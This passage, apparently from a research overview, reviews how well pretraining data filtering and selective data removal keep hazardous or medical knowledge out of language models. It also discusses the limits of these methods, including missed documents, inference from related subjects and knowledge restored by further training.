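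With groups of 24,453 documents, the corpus has about 16,800 groups and the limit rises to about 2,400 bits. That is still far too few for a language model, although a positive δ would allow more.

### Results from other filters

Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic got a smaller effect with a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter reduced a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret.

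Chen and colleagues' experiments also show that a filter's recall, measured before training, can be a poor guide to how much hazardous knowledge the filter will keep out. They had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones, and tested five of their six kinds of classifier on those. A large model that followed written instructions about what to flag performed best. But when they used it to double-check the documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly increased the hazardous score. The smaller classifier worked better alone. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

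The strongest published results come from filtering parts of documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They chose medicine because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous knowledge. They trained the models on educational web pages. One filter deleted whole documents about medicine. Another labelled individual tokens, then either replaced the medical ones with a placeholder or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them.

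The largest model trained with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Token filtering also reduced the rate of correct written answers to common health questions about tenfold.

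Token filtering works better because many documents mix medical text with other material. A history of a city might include one paragraph on how doctors treated a plague, and a document filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole history. For the same increase in error on medical text, filtering tokens harmed the model's predictions of biology text less than filtering documents did.

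Both filters became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because one might expect larger models to fill in the gaps more easily. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a factor of 7,000 in text prediction does not mean a model is 7,000 times less useful to someone with a medical question.

Leading developers have published little about their own filters. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). *Deep Ignorance* notes that no developer that mentions such filtering explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

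### Deleting part of a domain

If a small part of a domain carries most of its influence, a developer might not need to find every document. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo develop this idea in the paper they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025). They treat the unwanted topic as a probability distribution p₁, the material to keep as p₂, and the edited dataset as p. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they require

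KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ β.

The first condition moves the edited data at least a distance α from the topic, and the second keeps it within β of everything else. A model fitted to such data provably predicts the topic correspondingly badly and the other material nearly as well as it could. A domain budget instead limits how far a model can be from one trained without the topic.

For two bell curves of equal width, they calculate the smallest possible β for each α:

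β = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))², when α is at least KL(p₁‖p₂).

Suppose KL(p₁‖p₂) is 2. Deleting the whole topic leaves only p₂, which gives α = 2 and β = 0. Increasing α to 4.5 requires increasing β to 0.5, because the edited data then has to be further from the topic than the harmless data is.

The formula also implies that even complete deletion can move the data only as far from the topic as the harmless material already is. If ordinary virology closely resembles hazardous virology, that distance is small, and a model trained on the remaining data may still predict hazardous text quite well.

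The method ranks examples for deletion by how unlike the wanted data they are and, in its best version, also by how typical they are of the topic. The table compares that version with random deletion on three tasks. For each task, the effect is how well a classifier trained on the edited data still recognised the unwanted class.

| Unwanted class | Share deleted | Effect | Share needed at random |
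|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with profanity, in a set of toxic comments | about 80% | recognition falls from 88% to about 70% | 95% |
| Spam text messages | 70% | recognition falls to 60% | 90% |
| Photographs of cats | 50% | accuracy halves | about 80% |

The paper reports that halving accuracy, or achieving a similarly strong effect, required deleting 15% to 82% less data than removing the whole class. Performance on the remaining material changed little, except that deleting nearly all the profane comments made the classifier worse at judging other comments.

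These savings would not help much with a hazardous topic, where halving a model's accuracy is not enough. Deleting four-fifths of a 3.9-million-document domain would still leave 780,000 documents. The classifiers were also small, and recognising spam is much easier than explaining a laboratory method. But the results do show how little partial deletion achieves, since the classifier's ability to recognise profane comments hardly changed until about four-fifths of those comments had been deleted.

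A follow-up, *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), replaces the original definition with one based on how well a statistical test can tell distributions apart. The new definition includes the original as a special case, and the paper extends the theory from single numbers to data with many dimensions, which is closer to real text.

### What survives exclusion

Every filter misses some hazardous documents. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of labelled test documents, which were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. If it did equally well on the web, about 80,000 of the domain's documents would have stayed in the corpus. The true number may be higher, since forum posts and news articles use fewer technical terms. Adding VaultGemma's level of noise would not reliably hide that many documents, because VaultGemma's settings give no useful limit for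 even 1,000 closely aligned sequences.

Still, the filtered models scored close to chance when the prompt didn't list the answer options, so whatever they learned from the missed documents was too little for that test to detect. A developer with an imperfect classifier can also lower its threshold, which removes more hazardous material but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this approach could make filtering with low-quality classifiers highly effective, given enough pretraining compute.

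Another approach is to collect the knowledge in a designated part of the model during training and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that the main difficulty with filtering is labelling hazardous data accurately at scale, and that this approach works better than filtering when labels are missing. In principle, once labelled examples have caused the model to store a subject in one part, it tends to store what it learns from unlabelled examples on that subject there too.

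Models can also learn something about a domain from short fragments. GPT-2's training data consisted of English documents, some of which contained a phrase or two of French. Rathi and Radford recount that the model picked up some basic French. A document filter would have had to delete a lot of good English to prevent this.

Even if a filter removes everything about a domain, a model can still infer some of it from neighbouring subjects. A model that knows how to grow harmless bacteria already knows much of how to grow harmful ones. In its account of GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use capabilities, Anthropic warns that some of these capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them cleanly.

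The experiments so far do not show how serious this is. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. Its questions mostly test such precise facts, and its models were not trained to reason at length. A model that can reason through unfamiliar problems might reconstruct a missing method from ordinary biology, and a multiple-choice test of a 6.9-billion-parameter model would not reveal that.

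Models can also use material they first receive after training. To test this, the team had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Leaving the papers out of training kept the filtered models from learning the facts, but not from understanding a passage that stated them. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

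Further training on the subject can also restore some of the knowledge. The filtered models resisted this much longer than models whose only safeguards were added after training, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with relevant documents in the prompt. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien writes that filtering alone is not enough for models with public weights, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite for text prediction in small models, but they did not test what a model can do with documents it finds later.

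A developer that keeps its weights private can benefit from a model's ability to use new material. *Deep Ignorance* suggests training one model without the hazardous documents and letting only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, connect it to a database of those documents.
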